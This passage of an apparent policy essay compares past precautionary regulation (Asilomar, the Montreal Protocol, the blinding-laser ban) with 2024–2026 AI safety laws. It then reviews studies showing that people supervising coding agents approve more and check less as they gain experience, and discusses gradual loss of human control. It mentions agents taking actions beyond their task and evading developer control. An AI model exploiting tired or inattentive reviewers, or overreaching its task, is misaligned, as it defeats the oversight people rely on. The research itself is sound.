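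Few people had to agree to restrain recombinant DNA research, because only a small number of laboratories could do it. Most of them depended on public grants that the NIH or its foreign counterparts could withdraw. The sacrifices were also modest. Some scientists lost months or a few years, and universities paid for safer rooms, but nobody yet had a product to sell. The first drug made with recombinant DNA, human insulin, reached the American market only in 1982.

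The pause lasted about seven months. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s, when further research suggested that the risks were much smaller than people had feared. Critics, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the restrictions had been a mistake. Another reading is that the rules worked as temporary rules should, because they stayed in place while the danger was unknown and were loosened as evidence came in. A more serious weakness is that Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that went on to use genetic engineering on dangerous microbes. The scientists at Asilomar could restrain one another, but they could not stop a government that wanted the dangerous result.

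### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would damage the ozone layer. CFCs do not break down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

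The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 based on a prediction that they would damage the ozone layer, before anyone had measured an ozone loss that they could attribute to CFCs. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, but other uses of CFCs kept growing. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which they promised to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs.

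Two months later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third in the southern spring. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrialised countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century.

It is hard to say how much the ozone hole influenced the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that the talks did not rest on it, because nobody had yet explained it. Scientists did not announce strong evidence linking the hole to CFCs until about two weeks after the signing. But delegates and voters at home knew about the hole during the talks. Its influence is clearer in the 1990 agreement to phase out CFCs completely, which governments reached after the cause was established.

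The ozone hole was a warning shot rather than a triggering disaster, because nobody could attribute a death to it. The Montreal Protocol therefore counts against the claim, as defined here, that a disaster is necessary. It is much weaker evidence that argument alone is enough, because in the eleven years when governments had only the theory that CFCs destroy ozone, a few of them banned CFC spray cans and no treaty limited CFC production.

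Conditions for a treaty on CFCs were unusually favorable. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. In 1986 DuPont indicated that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers already faced rules at home, so a treaty that bound their European competitors suited them. This is the reverse of the trap Russell described, in which an AI company that stops alone is overtaken. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out and gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. From 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change.

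The Montreal Protocol has lasted, and every member of the United Nations has joined it. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover around the middle of this century. Air samples have revealed cheating. In 2018 researchers reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

### The ban on blinding lasers

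Armies have long used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. By the 1980s, several were also developing lasers meant to damage eyes. A portable version could burn a soldier's retina from far away, before the soldier knew anyone was aiming, and doctors could not repair the injury.

Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together eye doctors, lawyers and military experts to study it. By 1995 a Chinese state company was selling a portable blinding laser, and the US Army was close to buying one. The American government had resisted a ban but changed its position that September. In October, at a conference in Vienna, governments adopted a protocol that forbids using or transferring lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The protocol took effect in 1998.

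Blinding lasers are the clearest of the three cases of restraint before a disaster. There had been reports of laser eye injuries in the Iran-Iraq War, but no army had blinded soldiers in large numbers. The campaign against the weapons relied on medical evidence about what they would do and on the prospect of thousands of young people coming home blind.

The armies that had to accept the ban gave up little. They kept their range-finders and guidance lasers, and they may still use lasers to dazzle people temporarily or to disable sensors. The protocol also does not cover blindness caused as a side effect of a permitted use. Commanders had other ways to stop an enemy soldier, and they had reason to worry about their own pilots if blinding lasers spread. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, were central to the defence plans of the states that held them.

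The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections, but nobody has documented widespread use of these weapons in war since then. Their limited usefulness may be part of the reason, and its effect is difficult to separate from that of the law.

### Four AI laws passed without an AI disaster

Legislatures had already passed all four of the main laws on advanced AI when the Hugging Face incident became public on 21 July 2026, so the incident cannot be why they passed them. But only California's law and parts of the EU's were in force on that date.

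| Law | Signed | In force | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | 1 August 2024, with duties phased in from February 2025 | "Without undue delay" for the most capable general models; usually 15 days for high-risk systems | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
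| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois date is the closest to the incident, as the governor signed the bill two weeks before the news broke. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported from the signing in Chicago on 6 July. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) also gives 6 July, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July.

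The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The laws address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

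California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they test for such risks and what they do about them. They must also publish a report with each new model, regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally, and protect employees who report dangers. New York and Illinois require similar frameworks and reports.

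### How the stronger versions failed

California's legislature had already passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to turn off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have required them to hire an outside auditor every year, according to *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

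Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and ignored whether models were used in risky settings. He then set up an expert group, and SB 53 followed its recommendations. The new law still singles out models by the computing power used to train them. The biggest change was that companies' duties were lighter, and an analysis by the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch". This suggests that the burden on companies mattered at least as much as the method of choosing models.

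As the legislature first passed it, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could have sought an injunction, and fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers would also have had to report some dangerous failures before anyone was hurt, such as a model acting on its own or a critical breakdown of safety controls.

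Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of its text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed it after legislators agreed to amend it. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) dates the enactment to 19 December 2025, so New York had a ban on unreasonably risky models on paper for about three months before the amending law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced that text with a version close to California's. Hochul's stated reason was that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

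Two large American legislatures passed these bills without any disaster. The bills would have given a state some power over whether a dangerous model could run. In each case, one governor kept the bill from becoming law as passed. The votes probably overstate the support, since it may be easier to vote for a strict bill when a governor is likely to weaken it. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that societies have almost no chance of keeping control of advanced AI without a disaster first.

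The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, a requirement that California had dropped. Only five senators voted against the bill and the House passed it unanimously, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said at the signing that the harms were no longer theoretical. Dougherty reported that he mentioned an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack on a water utility in which someone had used AI. Someone who thinks a disaster is necessary could argue that people had already died by then. But Illinois largely copied laws that California and New York had passed the year before, and the opening findings of California's SB 53 refer to an expert report and testimony about what AI might soon be able to do, with no mention of an accident.

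### What the EU law adds, and what it has delayed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The closest thing to a European AI disaster was a scandal in the Netherlands, where the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. Supporters of the Act often mentioned it. But the Commission's president had promised a law on AI in 2019, before the scandal brought down the Dutch government.

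Since February 2025, the Act has banned a few uses of AI, including some kinds of manipulation and social scoring. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

The rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that sorts job applicants or helps to run a power grid, were due to start on the same day. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The economic commentator Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, noted in October that the EU was delaying parts of the Act. The high-risk rules include the Article 14 duty of human oversight, which is the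 part of the Act closest to meaningful oversight by a person, so that duty may also be delayed.

### Can anyone stop a model under these laws?

None of the three state laws gives an official the power to halt a model because it is dangerous. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This resembles a licence, but the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the laws do not make approval depend on safety. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

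At their strongest, the state laws hold large developers to their own promises. Suppose a company's framework commits it not to release a model that can give expert help with a biological weapon until the safeguards pass a particular test. If the company releases the model without running the test, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. The company could also weaken the promise first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

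The Illinois audits will make it harder for a company to break such a promise quietly, but they will not test whether the promise was good enough. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its framework exactly and still release something risky. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without any national standards. Both complaints arise because nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a safe enough model.

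New York has the most room to strengthen its law without going back to the legislature. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act "as needed", while California's agency has no such broad power. The firm also warns that the state laws could be prime targets for the Trump administration, which has told federal agencies to challenge state rules it considers too burdensome.

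The EU law goes further. The Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Europe therefore gave the Commission legal power to get a model off a large market, and did so without an AI disaster. By the definition used here, that is a strong control, and it counts against the claim that a disaster is necessary. But the Act does not cover military uses, and it governs only what companies put on the European market, so a company could withdraw a model from Europe and go on developing it in California.

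Some sponsors of the American laws doubt that the laws are enough. In September 2026 five of them published a statement on the recent behaviour of AI agents, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They write that coordinated efforts to pace development are "likely the only mechanisms" that can prevent a catastrophe. They ask the companies to negotiate an agreement on pacing themselves and let outsiders verify it, because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act.

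### Which conditions hold for AI

Restraint was easiest where few people had to agree, and AI partly meets this condition. Training the most advanced models takes so much money and computing power that only a small number of companies can do it. But the rivalry between the United States and China divides these companies, and the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had no comparable divide. The number of companies may also grow. Newsom's warning about smaller, specialised models did little to justify leaving the largest ones alone, but it does give good reason to expect that a rule for a handful of companies will cover less of the danger over time.

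The lack of a cheap substitute is probably the biggest difference. A refrigerator cools just as well with another gas, and an army without blinding lasers still has rifles. A weaker AI system can replace a more advanced one in some jobs, but much of the value of advanced AI lies in the jobs that weaker systems cannot do. The research OpenAI already gets from its agents gives some idea of what a company would give up by stopping. The lack of a substitute is a much bigger obstacle to strong controls than to weak ones. Publishing a framework costs a company very little, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic could support the Illinois bill.

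Evidence about AI is also harder to agree on. Once scientists had the measurements from Antarctica, they could test rival explanations, and within about two years most accepted that CFCs were responsible. Doctors could show what a laser does to a retina. Tests of AI systems can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but whether it would do so in ordinary use is more open to dispute. The biologists paused with even less evidence. This was easier because they were pausing only particular experiments for a short time and could expect to learn more soon.

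Governments also knew exactly what they were limiting. The laser protocol covers a weapon designed for one purpose, and the Montreal Protocol listed specific chemicals. The American AI laws use computing power as a stand-in for danger because nobody can measure danger directly. Chisholm argues that rules written before any harm occurs tend to miss the risks that turn out to matter, and that courts learn more from real cases. He allows exceptions when lawmakers name a specific danger, show that existing law falls short and fit the remedy to it. The laser ban easily meets those conditions. The early DNA rules give his general point some support, since they proved stricter than necessary. Relying on courts works less well for the worst AI risks. A court can make an airline pay for a chatbot's false promise, but it cannot fully compensate the victims of a disaster if the damages exceed what the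 responsible company is worth.

Checking compliance matters more for AI than it did for lasers, because a company or state that cheated could gain much more. For CFCs, compliance could be checked with air samples, which work even when a country refuses inspectors. No equivalent method can yet show what a company is training inside its own data centres, so outsiders would need the company's cooperation, or at least records from its chip and electricity suppliers.

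The agreement that Bores and colleagues want is closest to the biologists' 1974 pause. It would start with the people doing the work and last until safety research had caught up. The biologists had a public funder that could turn a voluntary pause into grant conditions. But AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, who generally want faster progress, so a pacing agreement would need some other penalty for a company that broke it.

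## Do people check coding agents less as they get used to them?

The EU's duty of human oversight works only if the person responsible is still paying attention when an AI system makes a mistake. Coding agents offer some of the best evidence on whether people keep paying attention, because programmers supervise them every day and the software records what they approve. Several studies from 2026 suggest that people check each action less as they gain experience. It is harder to tell whether they have become careless or have good reason to trust the agent.

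If people stop checking only because nothing has gone wrong so far, they could give up much of their control during a long period without accidents, when nobody is calling for new rules.

### Earlier experiments with automation

Psychologists call it *automation complacency* when people monitor a machine less closely once they have come to expect it to work. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the best-known demonstration in 1993. Volunteers who were not pilots did three jobs at once on a simplified flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick, balanced the fuel in several tanks, and watched a set of engine gauges. An automatic system was supposed to detect and fix faults on the gauges, and the volunteers had to step in when it missed one.

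For some volunteers, the system caught the same share of faults throughout, either about 88% or about 56%. For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Volunteers with the constant system noticed about a third of the faults it missed, while those with the changing system noticed about four-fifths. In a second experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the faults the system missed, with either kind of system.

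People therefore seem to relax when a machine performs steadily and they have other work to do. A programmer who writes email while an agent runs in another window meets both conditions. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They also found that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not cure it.

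### What Claude Code users do as they gain experience

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. When Anthropic studied how people supervise it, the agent asked for permission by default before each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users can turn on *auto-approve* to let it act without asking, and can still interrupt it at any time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions.

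Anthropic interprets the two trends to mean that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. New users who approve every step can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong.

The same figures also fit a less reassuring explanation. Suppose two programmers both use auto-approve. One watches the agent's output and stops the agent as soon as it opens a file it has no reason to touch. The other answers email, comes back after twenty minutes and stops the agent because it is stuck. Both auto-approved a session and interrupted a turn, so they look identical in the data, but only the first was monitoring the agent.

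People's reasons for interrupting are consistent with both explanations. In about 32% of interruptions, users gave the agent missing technical context or corrected it. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. These figures don't count the faulty actions that users missed, so they can't show how well anyone was supervising.

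Experienced users may also have differed from other users before they started. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five or more a day. People that keen to use a coding agent may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

Some of the trust was probably deserved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it. Over the same months, staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

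The company also looked at agents that customers had built on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones, which are the hardest to judge. This gap may have little to do with trust, because complex tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve one by one.

### Approving without reading

*Approval fatigue* is the habit of approving requests without much thought after seeing too many of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most requests are for safe, routine commands that a careful supervisor would also approve. The company also found that users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they do push back when a request requires more thought.

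Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous requests by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

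This is the most direct evidence that people get worse at judging requests as they answer more of them, but it has weaknesses. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so a mistake would have mattered little to them. Anthropic published the results to explain why an automated check would replace most permission requests by default, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

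For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with an agent's permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had worked reliably. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but saw so many similar requests that they "stopped caring".

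Salerno and colleagues think the 33.6% figure is probably an underestimate, because people were reporting their own carelessness. But 76.6% said they checked requests more carefully when the agent wanted to write files, delete files or gain extra privileges. If so, they were focusing their attention on actions that could do more damage.

Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes do not necessarily review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they review both the code and the actions an agent asks to take. An action can do harm, such as exposing a password, without leaving any trace in the code. Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67% did, but the gap is too small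 for the survey to establish a difference.

Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were not more careful either. Of this group, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. They surveyed volunteers only once, so they can't tell whether anyone became less careful over time or what caused the gap. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that news of near misses is enough to make individual supervisors more careful.

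Baum and colleagues proposed replacing step-by-step approval with rules set in advance and logs read afterwards. The early evidence on this approach is discouraging. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. People who wrote their own rules blocked fewer of the actions that went beyond the agent's task than people who judged each action as it came. Most of their rules required the agent to ask them, and they then approved most of the overreaching actions themselves. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey recorded or audited what their agents did.

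### Work that looks right

Permission requests are only one part of supervision. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it act, and reviewing the result. The developers aimed for efficient oversight and accepted that it would not be perfect. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the interviews mostly describe heavy users at a well-equipped company.

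Users can review plans superficially too, even though they reject plans much more often than single actions. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners about the plans that agents write before they start coding. Six skimmed the plans, limited their time on them or approved them with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. They often had a sensible reason, such as being able to undo the work or expecting to inspect the finished code. But one just pressed "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" after getting used to confirming things.

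Checking the finished code is a weaker safeguard when the fault is hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew the programming language Python six short tasks each, with a coding agent to help. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a silent fault that the tests did not detect. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

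The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults (39%). In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the required tests, but much of it could not have exposed the fault. In one task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not have revealed this. Participants could have found the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, then checking whether the balance came to zero.

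People also had little idea when they had missed a fault. In 34 of 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Better programmers found more of the silent faults, but people who often used agents did no better than those who rarely used them.

A visible failure may have made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came in the task right after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the result is tentative. If it holds up, a single correct task was enough to undo the effect of a failure. Public attention also fades after a disaster, but far more slowly.

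The success rate on silent faults rose from 28% to 51% in the second half of the experiment, after Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Practice and feedback may each explain part of the gain. Programmers seldom get that kind of feedback at work, because no one can tell them about a fault that hasn't been found.

### Following the same reviewers for seven months

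Unlike these interviews, surveys and short experiments, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people at work over a long period. It used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review one another's changes. When a coding agent proposes a change there, a human reviewer can approve it, comment on it or ask for corrections. The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes by agents between January and July 2025. It compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

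Between the first and last tenths of people's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. Comments on particular lines of code fell 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and requests for corrections halved. About 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

Between January and June, approval of agents' changes rose, while approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, so reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. Nor were they simply approving easier work, because the agents' changes did not get smaller.

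Reviewers commented less as they approved more, so Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that they got used to the agents as their workload grew. But reviewers often comment because they have found a problem, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Reviewers might also have learned which jobs to give an agent. The companies behind the agents updated them during 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code.

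A follow-up paper weakens the case that reviewers became careless. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), which shares two authors with the original study, analysed 10,104 comments from the same dataset. It found no steady decline in the comments' vocabulary, information content or technical detail, or in how often a comment called for some action, and the average length barely changed. Reviewers were writing fewer comments, but these were about as substantial as before. This could be because they still read carefully and found less to criticise, or because they read only some of the changes.

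Felder and colleagues reasonably cite the original study as evidence that human supervision is not guaranteed to be effective. The study shows that reviewers' behaviour changed with experience, but it can't show that they let more faults through.

### How a safer agent can let more faults through

Even if people are right to trust an agent more, the number of faults they miss can still rise. The following figures are invented. A software team starts with an agent that takes 1,000 actions a month, and later uses a much safer one for far more work:

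| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per month | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of actions that are faulty | 1% | 0.1% |
| Faulty actions | 10 | 20 |
| Share of actions the team reviews | 90% | 30% |
| Share of faults caught in reviewed actions | 80% | 50% |
| Faults caught | 7.2 | 3 |
| Faults that pass | 2.8 | 17 |

The number of faults that get past review is *N* × *f* × (1 − *r* × *c*), where *N* is the number of actions, *f* is the share that are faulty, *r* is the share reviewed, and *c* is the share of faults in reviewed actions that reviewers catch. The share of the agent's actions that were faulty fell to a tenth of its earlier level, but the team used the agent twenty times as much, so it produced twice as many faults. The share of faults that got past the team, 1 − *r* × *c*, rose from 28% to 85%, so the number of missed faults grew about sixfold.

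Most of the increase came from weaker checking. If the team had kept to its original standard, 5.6 faults would have passed instead of 17, but it would have had to review 18,000 actions a month, up from 900. The team now reviews 30% of actions, or 6,000 a month, so its members could truthfully say that they are checking more than ever. Wu and colleagues surveyed real developers, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write.

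With the weaker checking, the agent's fault rate would have to fall further, to about 0.016%, for the team to get back to 2.8 missed faults a month. That is about a sixtieth of the starting rate.

The example assumes that faults are equally likely in every action. A team that knows which actions are more likely to contain faults can review those and miss fewer. If the 30% of actions it reviewed contained 80% of the faults, and it still caught 80% of those, about 7 faults would pass. The totals also don't measure how serious each fault is, and seventeen misspelled labels matter much less than one deleted database.

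### When is it reasonable to check less?

One could still argue that the team is behaving sensibly. The share of its actions with a missed fault fell from 0.28% to 0.085%, and it gets twenty times as much work done. Checking safe actions also takes time that people could spend on something more useful.

This reply is right about many cases. A check is worth making if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost. Suppose a check costs $1 of a programmer's time and catches 80% of faults. If 1% of actions are faulty, the check pays for itself when a fault would do more than $125 of damage. If only 0.1% are faulty, the threshold rises to $1,250. A rational supervisor would then stop checking small edits but keep checking anything that could erase customers' records.

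The psychologist Neville Moray made a similar objection to the older research on complacency. Even someone who checks each gauge as often as its reliability warrants will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. Researchers first need to know how often the person should have looked.

Some evidence also suggests that people can hand over a lot of work and do well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When users showed expert knowledge of the task, each instruction led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five for novices. Sessions at intermediate level or above ended in verified success 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novice sessions. But expertise here meant knowledge of the task, not long familiarity with the agent. One sign of expertise was what the user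 asked the agent to verify, so these experts may have been delegating more while still checking well.

The argument for checking less is weakest for rare and serious faults, because a supervisor learns very little about them from experience. Suppose she has watched an agent take 300 actions without a fault. If 1% of its actions were faulty, she would have had only about a 5% chance of seeing this, so she can be fairly sure that the agent is better than that. But if one action in 10,000 would delete a database, she would still have had about a 97% chance of seeing 300 clean actions, which is almost the same as if the agent had no such flaw.

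A level of checking that is rational for a developer can also be too low for other people. She saves time when she skips a check, but her employer's customers may suffer if the agent leaks their data.

People sometimes seem to adjust their checking to the stakes. In the 12 interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, several people said they deliberately accepted low-stakes work without checking it much. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One of them noticed this when an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

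Justified trust and complacency both lead to less checking, but they should look different in more detailed data:

| What to measure | Justified trust | Complacency |
|---|---|---|
| When people start checking less | After the agent's fault rate falls | As they gain experience, even if the fault rate stays the same |
| Dangerous or irreversible actions | People keep checking them | People check these less too |
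| Faults in the work they do review | They catch as large a share as before | They catch a smaller share |
| After an update makes the agent worse | They soon check more | They check no more until something visibly fails |

The evidence so far is mixed on whether people check less because of complacency or justified trust. Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had answered, which points to complacency. Most people in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they took extra care over risky requests, which points to justified trust. But although developers in Wu and colleagues' survey were most careful about letting an agent read passwords or other sensitive files, 21% often allowed it without close review. Both explanations are probably true, and complacency probably accounts for more of the decline for permission requests than for plans or finished code.

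To find out how much of each there is, researchers would need a count of an agent's faults that does not depend on its users finding them. Independent reviewers could produce one by inspecting a random sample of its work, including work that users had approved. Researchers would also need to test the same people repeatedly. Airports already do this with baggage screeners, using software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays and records who spots them. A company that runs a coding agent could put harmless fake requests into programmers' ordinary sessions, with their consent, and see whether the share they catch falls over the months.

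## Can control be lost gradually, with no disaster to stop it?

A programmer who stops reading an agent's requests gives up some control over it, but her employer can still withdraw the agent. The employer could lose control too through a series of small changes that each look sensible and cause no accident.

An insurance company might use coding agents to maintain its claims software. At first, two engineers read every change. As the agents get faster, changes pile up and the engineers begin to skim. After two years, they have written so little of the software themselves that they would struggle to find a serious fault even with plenty of time. A competitor with one reviewer per change releases features twice as fast. The insurer's managers see that the second reviewer has not rejected anything for a year, so they drop the second review. They can still switch the agents off, but nobody on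 the staff could then keep the claims system running.

### Which steps have evidence

Agents can already produce more work than people can review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this *oversight saturation*. The problem gets worse as a company adds agents. Reviewers come to trust the output too much, stop forming their own view of the task, and develop approval fatigue. Some then disengage, and over time they may lose the knowledge they need to judge the work. This can happen long before any failure gets through, so a company with a clean record can't assume that its reviewers are still effective.

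The studies of developers described earlier support the first part of this sequence, but coding may be unusual. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI systems in use across 26 fields. Most of these organisations still supervised their agents closely. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

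Review might become a formality as unread work piles up. Suppose the insurer's engineers can properly read 200 changes a day and the agents produce 300. After ten working days, 1,000 changes are waiting. The company can slow the agents down, hire more engineers or let the engineers read less carefully, and only the last option avoids an immediate loss of output or extra spending. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues more generally that review becomes nominal once the volume of material stays above what reviewers can handle. Companies may also find it hard to predict how much review they need. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, two systems had almost the same accuracy, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to make them equally reliable.

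Requiring more approvals can weaken oversight. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate. Sending every action to this reviewer let through a greater number of dangerous actions than sending only some. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it shows how the problem could arise but doesn't measure how large it is in practice.

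The evidence on fading skills is thinner. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper that draws on research from many fields, and much of the AI research it cites is early work or relies on self-reports.

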